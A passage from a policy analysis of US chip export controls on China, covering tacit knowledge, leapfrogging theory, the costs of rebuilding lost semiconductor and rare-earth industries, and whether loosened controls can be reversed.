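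The American scientists had badly underestimated the practical work. An early plan for their laboratory at Los Alamos called for fewer than 40 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The Soviet and British teams then tried to copy an American bomb design, but still took longer than the Americans had. British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, but none of them had worked on every part of the project, and their colleagues had to repeat many of the experiments.

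Later designers had powerful computers and decades of test results, yet they told the researchers that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook and given up because the subject was "too dynamic".

The comparison of dates is rough because each programme also had to produce uranium or plutonium, and some had much less money than others. The designers also had a motive to stress hands-on experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it did. Tacit knowledge may therefore delay a follower most at the beginning, before it has a competent organisation of its own. If the same is true of chipmaking tools, China could build its second generation of EUV machines much sooner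 after the first than its slow progress so far suggests.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that countries could copy foreign technology more easily a century ago. To gain from copying, a country needs laboratories, factories and skilled people suited to the technology, and it must obtain the knowledge before the technology becomes obsolete. Both requirements have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every additional part can interfere with many others.

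"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the German navy had at first ignored intelligence about the design. German companies could adapt what they already knew about steel, chemicals and instruments. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more access to foreign technology, including what its hackers stole, but in 2018 the aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22.

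Stolen plans are of little use to a country that lacks the machines to carry them out. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. A country can even lose the ability to make something it has made before. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

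Two cases a century apart cannot prove that complexity explains the different outcomes, since Germany and China differed in many other ways. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that export controls exist because technical barriers alone are not high enough, and that the theory neglects the arms trade. The second objection matters even more for chips, because China cannot buy an F-22, but before the controls its chipmakers could buy most of the machines their foreign competitors used.

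A company can get around its lack of tacit knowledge by buying a machine. MacKenzie calls this "black boxing". Somebody else has done the difficult work and sells the result as a device the buyer does not have to understand. A foundry that buys a lithography machine from ASML benefits from ASML's decades of experience without having to acquire that experience itself. The foundry must still learn to run its own process, but it can skip one of the hardest parts of the supply chain. By contrast, China could take apart and study an H200, or any of the many Nvidia chips it already has, without learning how TSMC gets a good yield.

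Know-how protects the lead best when the follower has to make its own chipmaking tools. Relaxing the controls on those tools would remove much of that protection.

### When experience helps the follower

Experience can also work against a leader. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers a theory of why technological leadership sometimes passes from one country to another. When a major new technology appears, it at first looks worse to the leader, which is very good at the old one. A country with little experience of the old technology has less to give up by switching, and lower wages can let it sell the new product at a competitive price.

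In the following invented example, wages are $50 an hour in the leading country and $10 in the other, and the new technology has a 20% learning curve.

| | Old technology | New technology at first | New technology after seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 hours, $500 | 40 hours, $2,000 | 8.4 hours, $420 |
| Follower | 100 hours, $1,000 | 40 hours, $400 | 8.4 hours, $84 |

The leader has no immediate reason to switch, because its cost would rise from $500 to $2,000. The follower can't compete using the old technology, but it can undercut the leader using the new one. After seven doublings of output, the follower needs fewer hours than the leader and also pays lower wages. If the leader switches only then, it starts at 40 hours. *Leapfrogging* (1991), an earlier version of the paper, makes explicit that the reversal depends on the new method eventually proving more productive.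 If the new method always took more than 10 hours, the follower would have cheap products but not the better technology.

Wages matter less in chipmaking, which relies heavily on machines, but subsidies could have the same effect. Export controls could too, if they turn restricted factories into training grounds for Chinese suppliers, as Triolo argues. Leapfrogging is therefore the most serious theoretical reason to think strict controls could cause the United States to lose its lead.

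But the leapfrogging theory doesn't fit much of what China is doing now. China's EUV prototype follows ASML's approach, and SMIC is using repeated exposures to extend an older technology. Huawei comes closer to a different method by combining many weaker processors, but Nvidia also links large numbers of chips. The theory also concerns occasional major changes that a leader has reason to resist, and TSMC has not resisted regular moves to new process nodes. Leapfrogging would become more plausible if a Chinese company found a cheaper way to make advanced chips without EUV machines, and TSMC and ASML had too much invested in EUV to adopt it.

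### Engineers who take their skills with them

Tacit knowledge is easiest to transfer through the people who have it. Former ASML engineers have reportedly worked on China's EUV prototype, which makes the machine more credible than one built from documents alone. Someone who has seen a machine work may know which designs failed and which small faults matter.

But each engineer knows only part of a complex product. Gilli and Gilli point out that more than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a single recruit from such a project could supply only a fraction of the knowledge needed. Britain had over 20 veterans of Los Alamos and still needed five years to build an atomic bomb. The ASML veterans could similarly save China a lot of time without bringing it close to volume production. Chinese engineers would still have to build the machine repeatedly and keep it running in a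 factory, and SMIC would have to develop a chipmaking process that uses it.

The same issue arises in memory, where China is closer to the leaders. An engineer who left SK hynix or Samsung for CXMT could help it avoid mistakes in stacking HBM. But if the old DRAM estimates still apply, CXMT would learn about three times as much from each chip it made as from one made by a competitor. American chip engineers changed employers more often than Japanese ones in the 1980s, but Irwin and Klenow's data were too imprecise to show whether this affected how much companies learned from other companies in their own country.

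A company can move its own know-how more easily, because its engineers have good reason to cooperate. In the early 1980s, IBM made the same memory chip in Germany and Vermont. Its engineers regularly compared faults at the two factories and reported that yields had risen at both. Even so, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it. It also found that yields improve because staff deliberately work on them, not automatically as a factory produces more.

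TSMC brought Taiwanese staff to its plant in Arizona partly because the United States can pay for a building and machines, but the people who know how to run TSMC's processes are mostly in Taiwan. Whether the skills stay in Arizona depends on how many American workers learn them before the Taiwanese staff go home. That could take a long time if chipmaking resembles American shipbuilding, where workers need six to eight years to reach 90% of full productivity, according to Gilli and Gilli. If the United States lost a lead in chips that depended on Taiwanese skill, it would also have difficulty restoring that lead on its own, however strict its export controls.

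### Could AI make know-how easier to transfer?

Software has already taken over some work that once required experienced people. In nuclear weapons design, large computer programs replaced much of the calculation people had done by hand. Designers still needed judgement to decide which approximations to trust, because a program that had reproduced the results of earlier tests could still fail on a new design. But MacKenzie notes that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can shift, since people can turn tacit skill into explicit rules or build it into machines.

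Gilli and Gilli were more sceptical about AI in particular. They thought it could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them, and compared it with the design software that had failed to predict a fault in the F/A-18 fighter. They were writing in 2019, and AI models have since improved so much that this assessment is a poor guide to what they can do today.

Chipmaking seems a promising place to use AI models, because factories record a great deal about every wafer. A model could look for patterns in those records that experienced engineers notice but can't explain, and then advise staff at another plant. It would have more trouble with anything nobody measures. The largest producers would probably benefit first, since they have the most data, and a company that had to close a factory would lose less if a model had captured what its staff knew.

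But such a model would also be easier to steal than a team of engineers. A spy at Los Alamos could take the drawings but not most of the skill. If AI captured the skill as well, leading chipmakers would have to guard their models as carefully as ASML's machines are guarded. Comparing new factories that use AI advice with similar ones that rely on visiting experts could help show how much of the skill AI has captured. If both reached good yields equally fast, experience would protect the current leaders much less than it has in the past.

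## What it has cost to rebuild lost chip and materials industries

When an industry leaves a country, its suppliers, customers and production skill gradually leave too. The United States and Japan have both spent heavily to bring such industries back, which gives some idea of what it would cost to restore a lost lead in chips. Foreign competition, falling prices and technical mistakes caused most of these losses, and few followed a loosening of export controls. They therefore help in estimating the cost of recovery, but they don't show whether selling chips to China would make a recovery necessary.

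Complete self-sufficiency would cost the most. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the world's main chip regions would have to invest at least $1 trillion up front for each to supply itself, including $350 billion to $420 billion in the United States, and that chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%. The association was lobbying for subsidies and against trade barriers at the time, but the scale is plausible, since one advanced factory can cost $20 billion. Actual rescue attempts have each covered only one part of the supply chain.

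### Why lost industries stay lost

Economists call a lasting change with a temporary cause hysteresis. For example, a mine or chip factory may close after two bad years and stay closed when prices recover. The owner of a working plant keeps it open as long as the price covers its running costs, because the money spent on construction can't be recovered by closing. Anyone starting again needs a price that also covers a new building, new machines and a long period of poor yields.

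Suppose a metal plant costs $60 per kilogram to run and another $30 per kilogram to build, spread over its lifetime output. An existing plant stays open at any price above $60, but nobody builds a new one without expecting at least $90. If the price drops from $100 to $50 for a few years, the plant closes. If the price then recovers to $80, the old plant would have been profitable to run, but a new one would not be worth building. A government could have kept the old plant open with a subsidy of $10 per kilogram during the slump, whereas at $80 a new plant would need the same subsidy for its whole life.

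The real difference is usually larger because when a plant closes, its chemical suppliers and repair firms lose their main customer, its trained staff find other work, and its buyers redesign their products around another company's parts. Each group then has a reason to wait for the others to return. A supplier will not set up beside a single factory with an uncertain future, and the factory costs more to run without local suppliers.

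### Memory chips

American companies created the market for DRAM, and in 1975 those that sold their chips to others supplied the whole US market, according to the Cato Institute, a pro-free-trade think tank. Japanese companies used memory chips to get back into world competition in the late 1970s, after their government had organised a large research effort (Flamm 1993). They kept investing through downturns, and many customers found their chips more reliable. In 1985 demand collapsed and memory prices fell by up to 90% within a year. Intel and most other American producers gave up DRAM, but Texas Instruments and Micron, then a small company in Idaho, continued.

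Washington tried trade policy first. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost, and a confidential letter set out the expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The US Commerce Department calculated minimum prices for the Japanese producers. These prices helped Micron survive, but American computer makers paid much more for memory in 1988. Most of the extra money went to Japanese companies, which still made most of the chips. Foreign companies reached the 20% share at the end of 1992.

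In 1987, 14 American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, for a total of roughly $870 million by 1996, and the members matched it. The companies were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods with each other, so the consortium soon concentrated on helping American makers of chipmaking equipment. Irwin and Klenow found that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they no longer duplicated each other's work.

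A more direct attempt to bring back DRAM production never got past the planning stage. In 1989 seven companies, including IBM and Intel, planned a jointly owned manufacturer called U.S. Memories, which would have cost about $1 billion. But memory was becoming cheap again, and too few computer makers were willing to invest or promise orders. The founders gave up in January 1990.

The United States regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993, seven years after the agreement, mostly by selling microprocessors and other designs in which Japanese companies were weaker. South Korea took the lead in memory. Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, invested through years of losses and became the largest producer in 1992. The American price floors also helped Samsung, because they applied only to Japanese companies. Micron eventually became one of the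 world's three main DRAM makers, partly by buying struggling competitors.

### How access to a market can decide who survives

*Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) uses a simulation to estimate how much their home market helped Japan's chipmakers. It covers the 16K DRAM generation of 1978 to 1983, the first chips that Japan exported on a large scale. Baldwin and Krugman estimate that American companies had 88% of the US market and 72% of third countries' markets, but only 13% of Japan's. The chips were interchangeable and cheap to ship, so the difference suggests that Japanese buyers favoured Japanese suppliers, whether or not their government told them to.

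In the model, each company decides how much capacity to build at the start of a chip's life and keeps it running until the end. Its yield improves with the number of batches it has made, so its output at any time is:

output = K^(1+θ) × t^θ

Here K is the company's capacity, t is the time since production began, and θ measures how quickly yield improves with experience. Baldwin and Krugman set θ at 0.39, based on an outside estimate of the learning curve. A company with twice the capacity therefore makes 2.6 times as many chips (2^1.39) for twice the money, so each chip costs about 24% less. Sales in one country thus lower a company's costs everywhere.

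Baldwin and Krugman modeled six American companies and three Japanese ones, and chose the remaining numbers so that the model reproduced the period's prices and market shares. In the model, the American companies' costs would have been about 6% lower than the Japanese companies' at equal output. The model matched the American companies' poor sales in Japan only if it included a hidden barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff.

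In a model that removes the barrier around Japan's home market, no Japanese company can make money by entering the chip market. Competition at home reduces their sales, which raises their cost per chip and reduces their sales further. A seventh American company enters instead, and the average price of a chip drops from $1.47 to about $1.30 in the United States and $1.37 in Japan. By this calculation, the closed home market turned Japanese companies into exporters, but it cost Japan's chip buyers more than its producers gained.

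The all-or-nothing result depends on large companies having a big cost advantage. With ordinary competition, the model would have supported only two companies, so Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that the real companies competed unusually weakly. They call the work "a preliminary attempt, not the final word". If yields improve with time alone, or if companies learn from their rivals as Irwin and Klenow later found, a company that loses access to a market suffers less. The model also treats each generation of chips as a separate contest.

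The simulation is still useful for thinking about China, because its results don't depend on which government closes the market. An American ban on processor sales protects Huawei in much the same way as Beijing's purchasing rules do. But the model lets every company buy as much capacity as it can pay for. The tool controls prevent that in China, so captive customers are worth less to Huawei than they were to Japanese chipmakers. They would be worth a lot more if SMIC could buy tools freely.

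### Lithography

The United States also lost the business of making the machines that print chip patterns. In 1978 the Massachusetts company GCA introduced the first commercially successful stepper, which projects a pattern onto one small area of a wafer after another. Customers grew unhappy with GCA's lenses and service, and Japan's Nikon overtook it in the mid-1980s. GCA then lost most of its orders in the 1985 slump.

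SEMATECH paid for improvements to GCA's new machines and helped test them. They were competitive by about 1990, but by then chipmakers had organised their factories around machines from Nikon and Canon. Few were willing to retrain staff and adjust their processes for a supplier that might not survive. GCA could not survive without their orders, and its owner, General Signal, closed it in 1993.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography gave the United States another chance to rebuild its lithography industry. From 1997 a consortium of Intel and several other companies paid about $250 million for EUV research at three American national laboratories. The research went well, but no American company was strong enough to turn it into a product, so the consortium admitted ASML, a Dutch company. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last large American lithography company, for $1.6 billion.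 ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research on EUV and other technology.

No American company makes complete lithography machines for leading-edge chips today. But ASML, the Dutch company that does, makes an essential part of them, the EUV light source, in San Diego at Cymer, which it bought in 2013. This has given Washington some influence over where the machines go, as long as the Dutch government cooperates. Keeping that influence costs much less than maintaining a whole lithography industry would.

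### Leading-edge manufacturing in the United States

Intel had the world's best manufacturing process until about 2018. It had planned to introduce a 10-nanometre process around 2016 but did not use it in volume production until 2019, partly because it tried to do too much with older lithography machines. TSMC moved ahead and adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography sooner.

Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and a 25% tax credit on investment in them, later raised to 35%. The Commerce Department awarded Intel $7.9 billion for its commercial factories and more for secure military production. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of unpaid awards into a stake of about 10% in Intel. This brought total federal support for the company to $11.1 billion, less than its 2024 net loss of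 almost $19 billion.

Intel shows signs of a technical recovery. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (July 2026) cited reports that yields on 18A, Intel's newest process, had climbed from 65% to as much as 85%. Intel was also reportedly moving production of 80% to 90% of the main processor parts for its Nova Lake computers from TSMC back to its own factories. If those reports are right, Intel has taken about eight years to become competitive again. It started with tens of thousands of experienced staff and a large computer processor business, which a country starting from nothing would lack.

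The other American strategy was to bring in the leading chipmaker, TSMC. The company planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona when it chose the site in 2020, and has since raised the figure to $265 billion. Its first factory there began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, four and a half years after the announcement. Yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. The US government contributed $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans, in addition to the tax credit.

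TSMC's Arizona operation lost $1.25 billion over four years before making a profit of NT$16.14 billion, or about $500 million, according to Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle*. Its profit in the first half of 2026 was around $1.1 billion, about 2.4% of TSMC's total, TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* (2026) reports. TSMC's previous American factory, WaferTech, did much worse. It took four years to run normally, and its margins stayed 20% to 25% below Taiwan's on identical products, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success*. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, called the early period "just a series of ugly surprises".

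TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says building a factory costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. An analyst at TechInsights estimates that production at TSMC's Arizona factory costs only 10% more than in Taiwan, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Arizona Facility Production Is Just 10% More Expensive Than Taiwan Facilities*.

Both figures can be right, because a factory's tools cost far more than its building and cost about the same everywhere. Suppose a factory in Taiwan needs a $4 billion building that lasts 20 years and $16 billion of tools that the company writes off over five. The annual cost is $0.2 billion for the building and $3.2 billion for the tools. If the building costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona, the total rises about 21%, from $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion. If these costs make up half the cost of a chip, the chip becomes about 10% more expensive.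 TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by two to four percentage points. It can easily bear this because it keeps about 66% of its revenue after production costs.

TSMC's Arizona site still sends finished wafers back to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. In July 2026 TSMC was only beginning preparatory work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. It has finished the building for a second chip factory and is installing the tools. A modern process has more than 1,000 steps, and qualifying the production lines can take up to a year, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that volume production of 3-nanometre chips should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than TSMC had planned.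 Over the next few years TSMC intends to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

If TSMC completes its announced factories, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona. The CHIPS Act has helped bring advanced production to the United States for much less public money than full self-sufficiency would cost, but a foreign company controls that production and keeps most of its capacity in Taiwan. It is also hard to know how much the subsidies contributed, because demand from American customers and the threat of tariffs gave TSMC other reasons to invest.

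### Japan's Rapidus

Japanese companies had about half of world chip sales in the late 1980s and now have less than a tenth. Korean competitors took their memory business, American companies dominated processors, and Japan's manufacturers stopped investing in new logic processes around 2010, at about 40 nanometres. In 2022 eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus to make leading-edge chips in Japan again. It aims to start at 2 nanometres with technology from IBM, skipping the generations that TSMC spent 15 years learning to produce.

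The Japanese government has paid for almost all of Rapidus. Its support, including factory subsidies and direct investment, had reached about ¥2.4 trillion (roughly $15 billion) by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* notes that the government is the largest shareholder and holds a golden share, which lets it veto share transfers and technology partnerships.

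Private investors have been much more cautious. Rapidus raised ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies in its February 2026 funding round, an average of about $33 million each. The commodity news service Argus reports that Rapidus is seeking around ¥1 trillion in private equity and more than ¥2 trillion in other private finance. The February round raised about a sixth of the equity target.

Rapidus has built its first factory in Hokkaido and made prototypes, and it plans to begin mass-producing 2-nanometre chips between October 2027 and March 2028. Reaching production a little over five years after its founding would be fast. Besides making chips that work, Rapidus will need to attract customers who could otherwise order from TSMC, which by then will have been making 2-nanometre chips for more than two years.

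### Rare earths and magnets

The Mountain Pass mine in California was once the world's main source of rare earths. Cheaper Chinese production and wastewater spills shut down most of its work around the turn of the century. The United States lost its magnet factories in the same period. General Motors sold its magnet subsidiary, Magnequench, in 1995 to a group that included Chinese companies, and production moved from Indiana to China over the following decade. The US government reviewed the sale and allowed it, so this loss comes closer than the others to following a permissive decision about technology.

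Private investors paid for the first attempt to rebuild US rare earth production. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, prices soared, and Molycorp spent more than $1 billion rebuilding the Mountain Pass mine. Prices then fell, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. MP Materials reopened the mine in 2017, but until 2022 at least 95% of its revenue came from ore concentrate that went to refiners in China, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025).

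In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to support MP Materials at every stage from mining rare earths to making magnets. It invested $400 million for a stake of about 15%, lent $150 million to separate heavy rare earths, and promised to buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years. Banks committed $1 billion for a new magnet factory, known as 10X, and Apple added $500 million for the company's existing one. The Pentagon also guaranteed a price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), the main rare earths in magnets, compared with the $51 MP received on average in 2024.

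The cost of that guarantee depends on the market price, because the Pentagon pays the difference when that price is below $110 per kilogram. In the first quarter of 2026, MP Materials (2026) received $42.3 million this way, compared with $72.2 million in revenue from its mining and refining business. By the autumn the market price had risen to about $100. MP expected about $8 per kilogram from the guarantee in the fourth quarter on sales of around 1,000 tonnes, or about $8 million in total (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). But if the company expanded to 6,500 tonnes a year and the price returned to its 2024 level, the guarantee would cost about $380 million a year (6.5 million kilograms × $59).

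Unlike an ordinary grant, a price guarantee keeps a foreign competitor from making the plant unprofitable by flooding the market. Kannan and colleagues mention a cobalt mine in Idaho that suspended operations when prices fell, even though the Pentagon had given its owner a grant. The MP guarantee also works better than the 1986 price floors for memory chips, which raised costs for American buyers and sent most of the money to Japanese producers. Taxpayers pay for the MP guarantee, and all of the money goes to MP. However, it puts other American companies at a disadvantage, because they would have to compete with MP without a guarantee of their own. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said that most of their projects "simply will not work at virtually any price", according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). He has an obvious interest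 in saying so, but Molycorp's bankruptcy gives his claim some support.

Magnets have taken MP longer than it expected. It planned to start commercial production in Texas by the end of 2025, but did not expect to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors until the last quarter of 2026. In between, it had to make trial magnets and have General Motors approve them. Deliveries to Apple should follow in 2027, and the 10X factory is due to begin commissioning in late 2028. The two factories could then make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The United States already used more than 16,000 tonnes in 2020, counting the magnets inside imported products.

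Money has been least effective in securing heavy rare earths, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars and weapons. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year can need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths, but Mountain Pass could supply less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium, the most important of these, so MP has to buy ore from others and recycle old magnets. Most of the world's heavy rare earths come from clays, and more than 99% of mining from those clays takes place in China and Myanmar.

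### What the money bought

| Industry | When and why it was lost | Rescue and money | Time | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memory chips | Mid-1980s; Japanese competition and a price collapse | 1986 agreement; about $870 million in federal money for SEMATECH | 7 years to regain the overall lead in chip sales | Micron survives; Korean companies lead in memory |
| US lithography | Mid-1980s; poor lenses and service at GCA | SEMATECH contracts; later $250 million from companies for EUV research | GCA closed about 6 years after SEMATECH began | No American maker of leading-edge machines; EUV light sources made in San Diego |
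| Intel's manufacturing lead | About 2018; delays to new processes | $11.1 billion in federal support, plus tax credits | 8 years so far | Reported yields of up to 85% on its newest process |
| Advanced foundry production in the US | Moved mainly to Taiwan as costs and scale grew | For TSMC, $6.6 billion in grants, plus loans and tax credits; the company plans $265 billion | 4.5 years to the first volume production | One factory in production and profitable; packaging still in Taiwan |
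| Japanese logic chips | About 2010; companies stopped investing in new processes | About $15 billion in state support for Rapidus | Just over 5 years planned | Prototypes; mass production due by March 2028 |
| US rare-earth magnets | 1990s and 2000s; cheap Chinese supply and the sale of Magnequench | Over $1 billion lost at Molycorp; then $550 million in Pentagon equity and loans, and a price guarantee | 3.5 years from the MP agreement to the start of the main factory | First sales of magnets beginning; heavy rare earths scarce |

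These amounts are not directly comparable, because some include only public money and others cover private investment. The table also leaves out the biggest costs in several cases, such as Intel's losses and the higher prices that computer makers paid for memory. But the rescues clearly became much more expensive. All the federal money that SEMATECH received over nine years would cover about five days of TSMC's expected investment in 2026. TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion that year, well over the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside for all manufacturing subsidies.

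Government money worked best in Arizona, where TSMC already had a proven process, experienced staff and customers waiting for chips. The subsidy mainly had to cover the extra cost of locating there. Government money has also worked fairly well at Mountain Pass, where MP Materials had the ore and needed protection against low prices. In both cases, government support made up a shortfall in an otherwise viable business.

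GCA had money and eventually a good machine, but its customers had left. Samsung also had a $4.7 billion grant and a nearly finished factory in Texas, but it slowed work because it lacked orders. The project recovered when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Rapidus may be the next to lack customers. Governments can help by promising to buy the product, as the Pentagon has done with magnets, but no government needs enough advanced chips to use a modern factory's full capacity.

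Rebuilding a supply chain can take longer than funding it. The Pentagon committed $400 million to MP Materials in a single agreement, but money cannot create the large deposit of heavy rare earths that the United States lacks. Arizona has modern chip factories but not yet the packaging plants they need, so chips made there to reduce dependence on Taiwan still have to cross the Pacific before they can be used. A country that rebuilds one stage of an industry may therefore remain as exposed as before until it rebuilds the next.

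Some efforts lacked capital. U.S. Memories failed because companies that wanted a secure supply of memory would not pay for it once prices fell. A secure supply benefits every buyer, including those who contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Private companies will rarely solve that problem by themselves, which is the best argument for public money in this field. It also means governments should expect to keep paying after a shortage ends.

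### Famous failures and quiet recoveries

These cases probably make recovery look harder than it is. People write more about industries that collapsed and rescues that cost billions than about companies that fell behind and caught up. The Korean company now called SK hynix nearly went bankrupt in 2001, survived because its creditors supported it, and later became the leading supplier of HBM. AMD gave up its factories in 2009, struggled for years, and then regained much of its business with processors made by TSMC. Governments also tend to step in only after private investors have refused, so public rescues include an unusually large share of difficult cases.

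A country that loses its lead in one product can also make up for it with another. Intel abandoned DRAM for microprocessors, which were far more profitable, and American companies later came to dominate the design of graphics chips and AI processors. If Washington had spent the 1990s subsidising memory factories, some of the engineers and money that went into those products might have gone into DRAM instead. Japan lost most of its chip production but still supplies most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that every chip factory needs.

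Such replacements help a country's income but do not always restore its security. American success in microprocessors did not give the Pentagon a new source of magnets, and Japan's strength in photoresist has not protected its carmakers from chip shortages. The replacements also took a decade or more to appear, and nobody in 1985 could have known that Nvidia, founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for video games, would supply most of the world's AI processors.

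## Whether loosened controls can be tightened again in time

Rebuilding a lost industry takes years, so tightening the controls again before the lead is gone would be far easier. New rules can take effect quickly, as the one on remote access did three days after BIS announced it. But they mostly govern what companies do next. Chinese companies would keep the chips they already own, engineers would keep what they have learned on foreign machines, and governments would remember how Washington behaved the last time it changed policy.

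### Chips already delivered

In the past, a generation of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, though that period may be shorter now that Nvidia releases new chips almost every year. By that measure, the H200, which went on sale in 2024, will drop out of frontier training around 2028 at the latest. It can run trained models for longer, and Chinese labs that can't buy newer chips have good reason to keep using old ones.

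A single shipment also matters less as the buyer's other compute grows. In a hypothetical example, imports add 50 units of compute to a Chinese stock of 100 and then stop.

| Imported chips as a share of China's compute | At delivery | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the stock doubles every year | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| The rest of the stock grows 30% a year | 33% | 28% | 23% | 19% |

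The effect of imported chips fades faster when China has plenty of other chips coming in, so a batch of H200s matters longest when the controls on chipmaking tools are working well. Some of the benefits also outlast the chips, including paying customers, engineers who have run large clusters, and trained models, which nobody can recall if they are open-weight and thousands of people have downloaded them.

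Washington could try to shorten the life of installed chips by stopping repairs and software updates, but so far it has avoided this. When BIS repeated in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, its guidance neither cut off servicing nor required data centres to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

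Rented chips are much easier to take away, because they sit in countries where the US can put pressure on the owner. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. How much of that compute Washington could still withdraw depends on the split between the two, which is hard to establish.

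The smuggled part may be large. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power for roughly a million H100s. Some of its evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, so the data don't show exactly how many AI chips arrived.

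### Machines and the skills they teach

Chipmaking tools would be the hardest export to take back because a lithography machine can run for decades, producing chips while its operators gain experience. The seller keeps some influence because the machines need spare parts and expert maintenance, but that influence can be limited. The memory maker YMTC equipped its factories largely with imported tools. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from its plants after the October 2022 controls, yet its share of flash-memory revenue has since approached SK hynix's.

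YMTC would probably have grown much more without the restrictions, so tightening late was better than nothing. But it did not undo what the company had already built. Know-how decays when production stops, as it did at Lockheed, and Chinese chipmakers with full order books have no reason to stop producing.

The loosening since 2025 has largely spared the controls on tools, which is the main reason to think Washington can still correct most of it.

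### What Beijing and the allies expect

There is little sign that a pause in the controls would persuade Beijing to slow its own chip programme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) concluded that the looser policy did not appear to be altering China's push to make its own AI chips and software. After Washington's reversals over the H20 chip, Chinese officials were already planning for another reversal.

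If Beijing never relied on American supply, the case for loosening is weaker, but Beijing would also lose less if the supply stopped and would have less reason to change course. The companies that bought H200s would be worse off, and even less willing to buy American chips the next time.

Allies may be harder to bring back. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict tools that their own companies would like to sell, partly because the United States gave up sales too. In 2025, in the same week that BIS issued its affiliates rule, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts. A month later Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of the Busan truce, and the Dutch soon suspended their order as well. The Dutch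 government had acted partly on its own worries about Nexperia's management, but any ally could see that China might retaliate against it over a policy that Washington then trades away.

The loosening of US controls has not yet led the Netherlands or Japan to drop their controls on chipmaking tools. The US has mostly loosened controls on finished processors, and neither country makes processors that compete with Nvidia's. If Washington began licensing better tools for China, ASML and Tokyo Electron would immediately ask for the same treatment, and getting all three governments to tighten controls again together would be very difficult.

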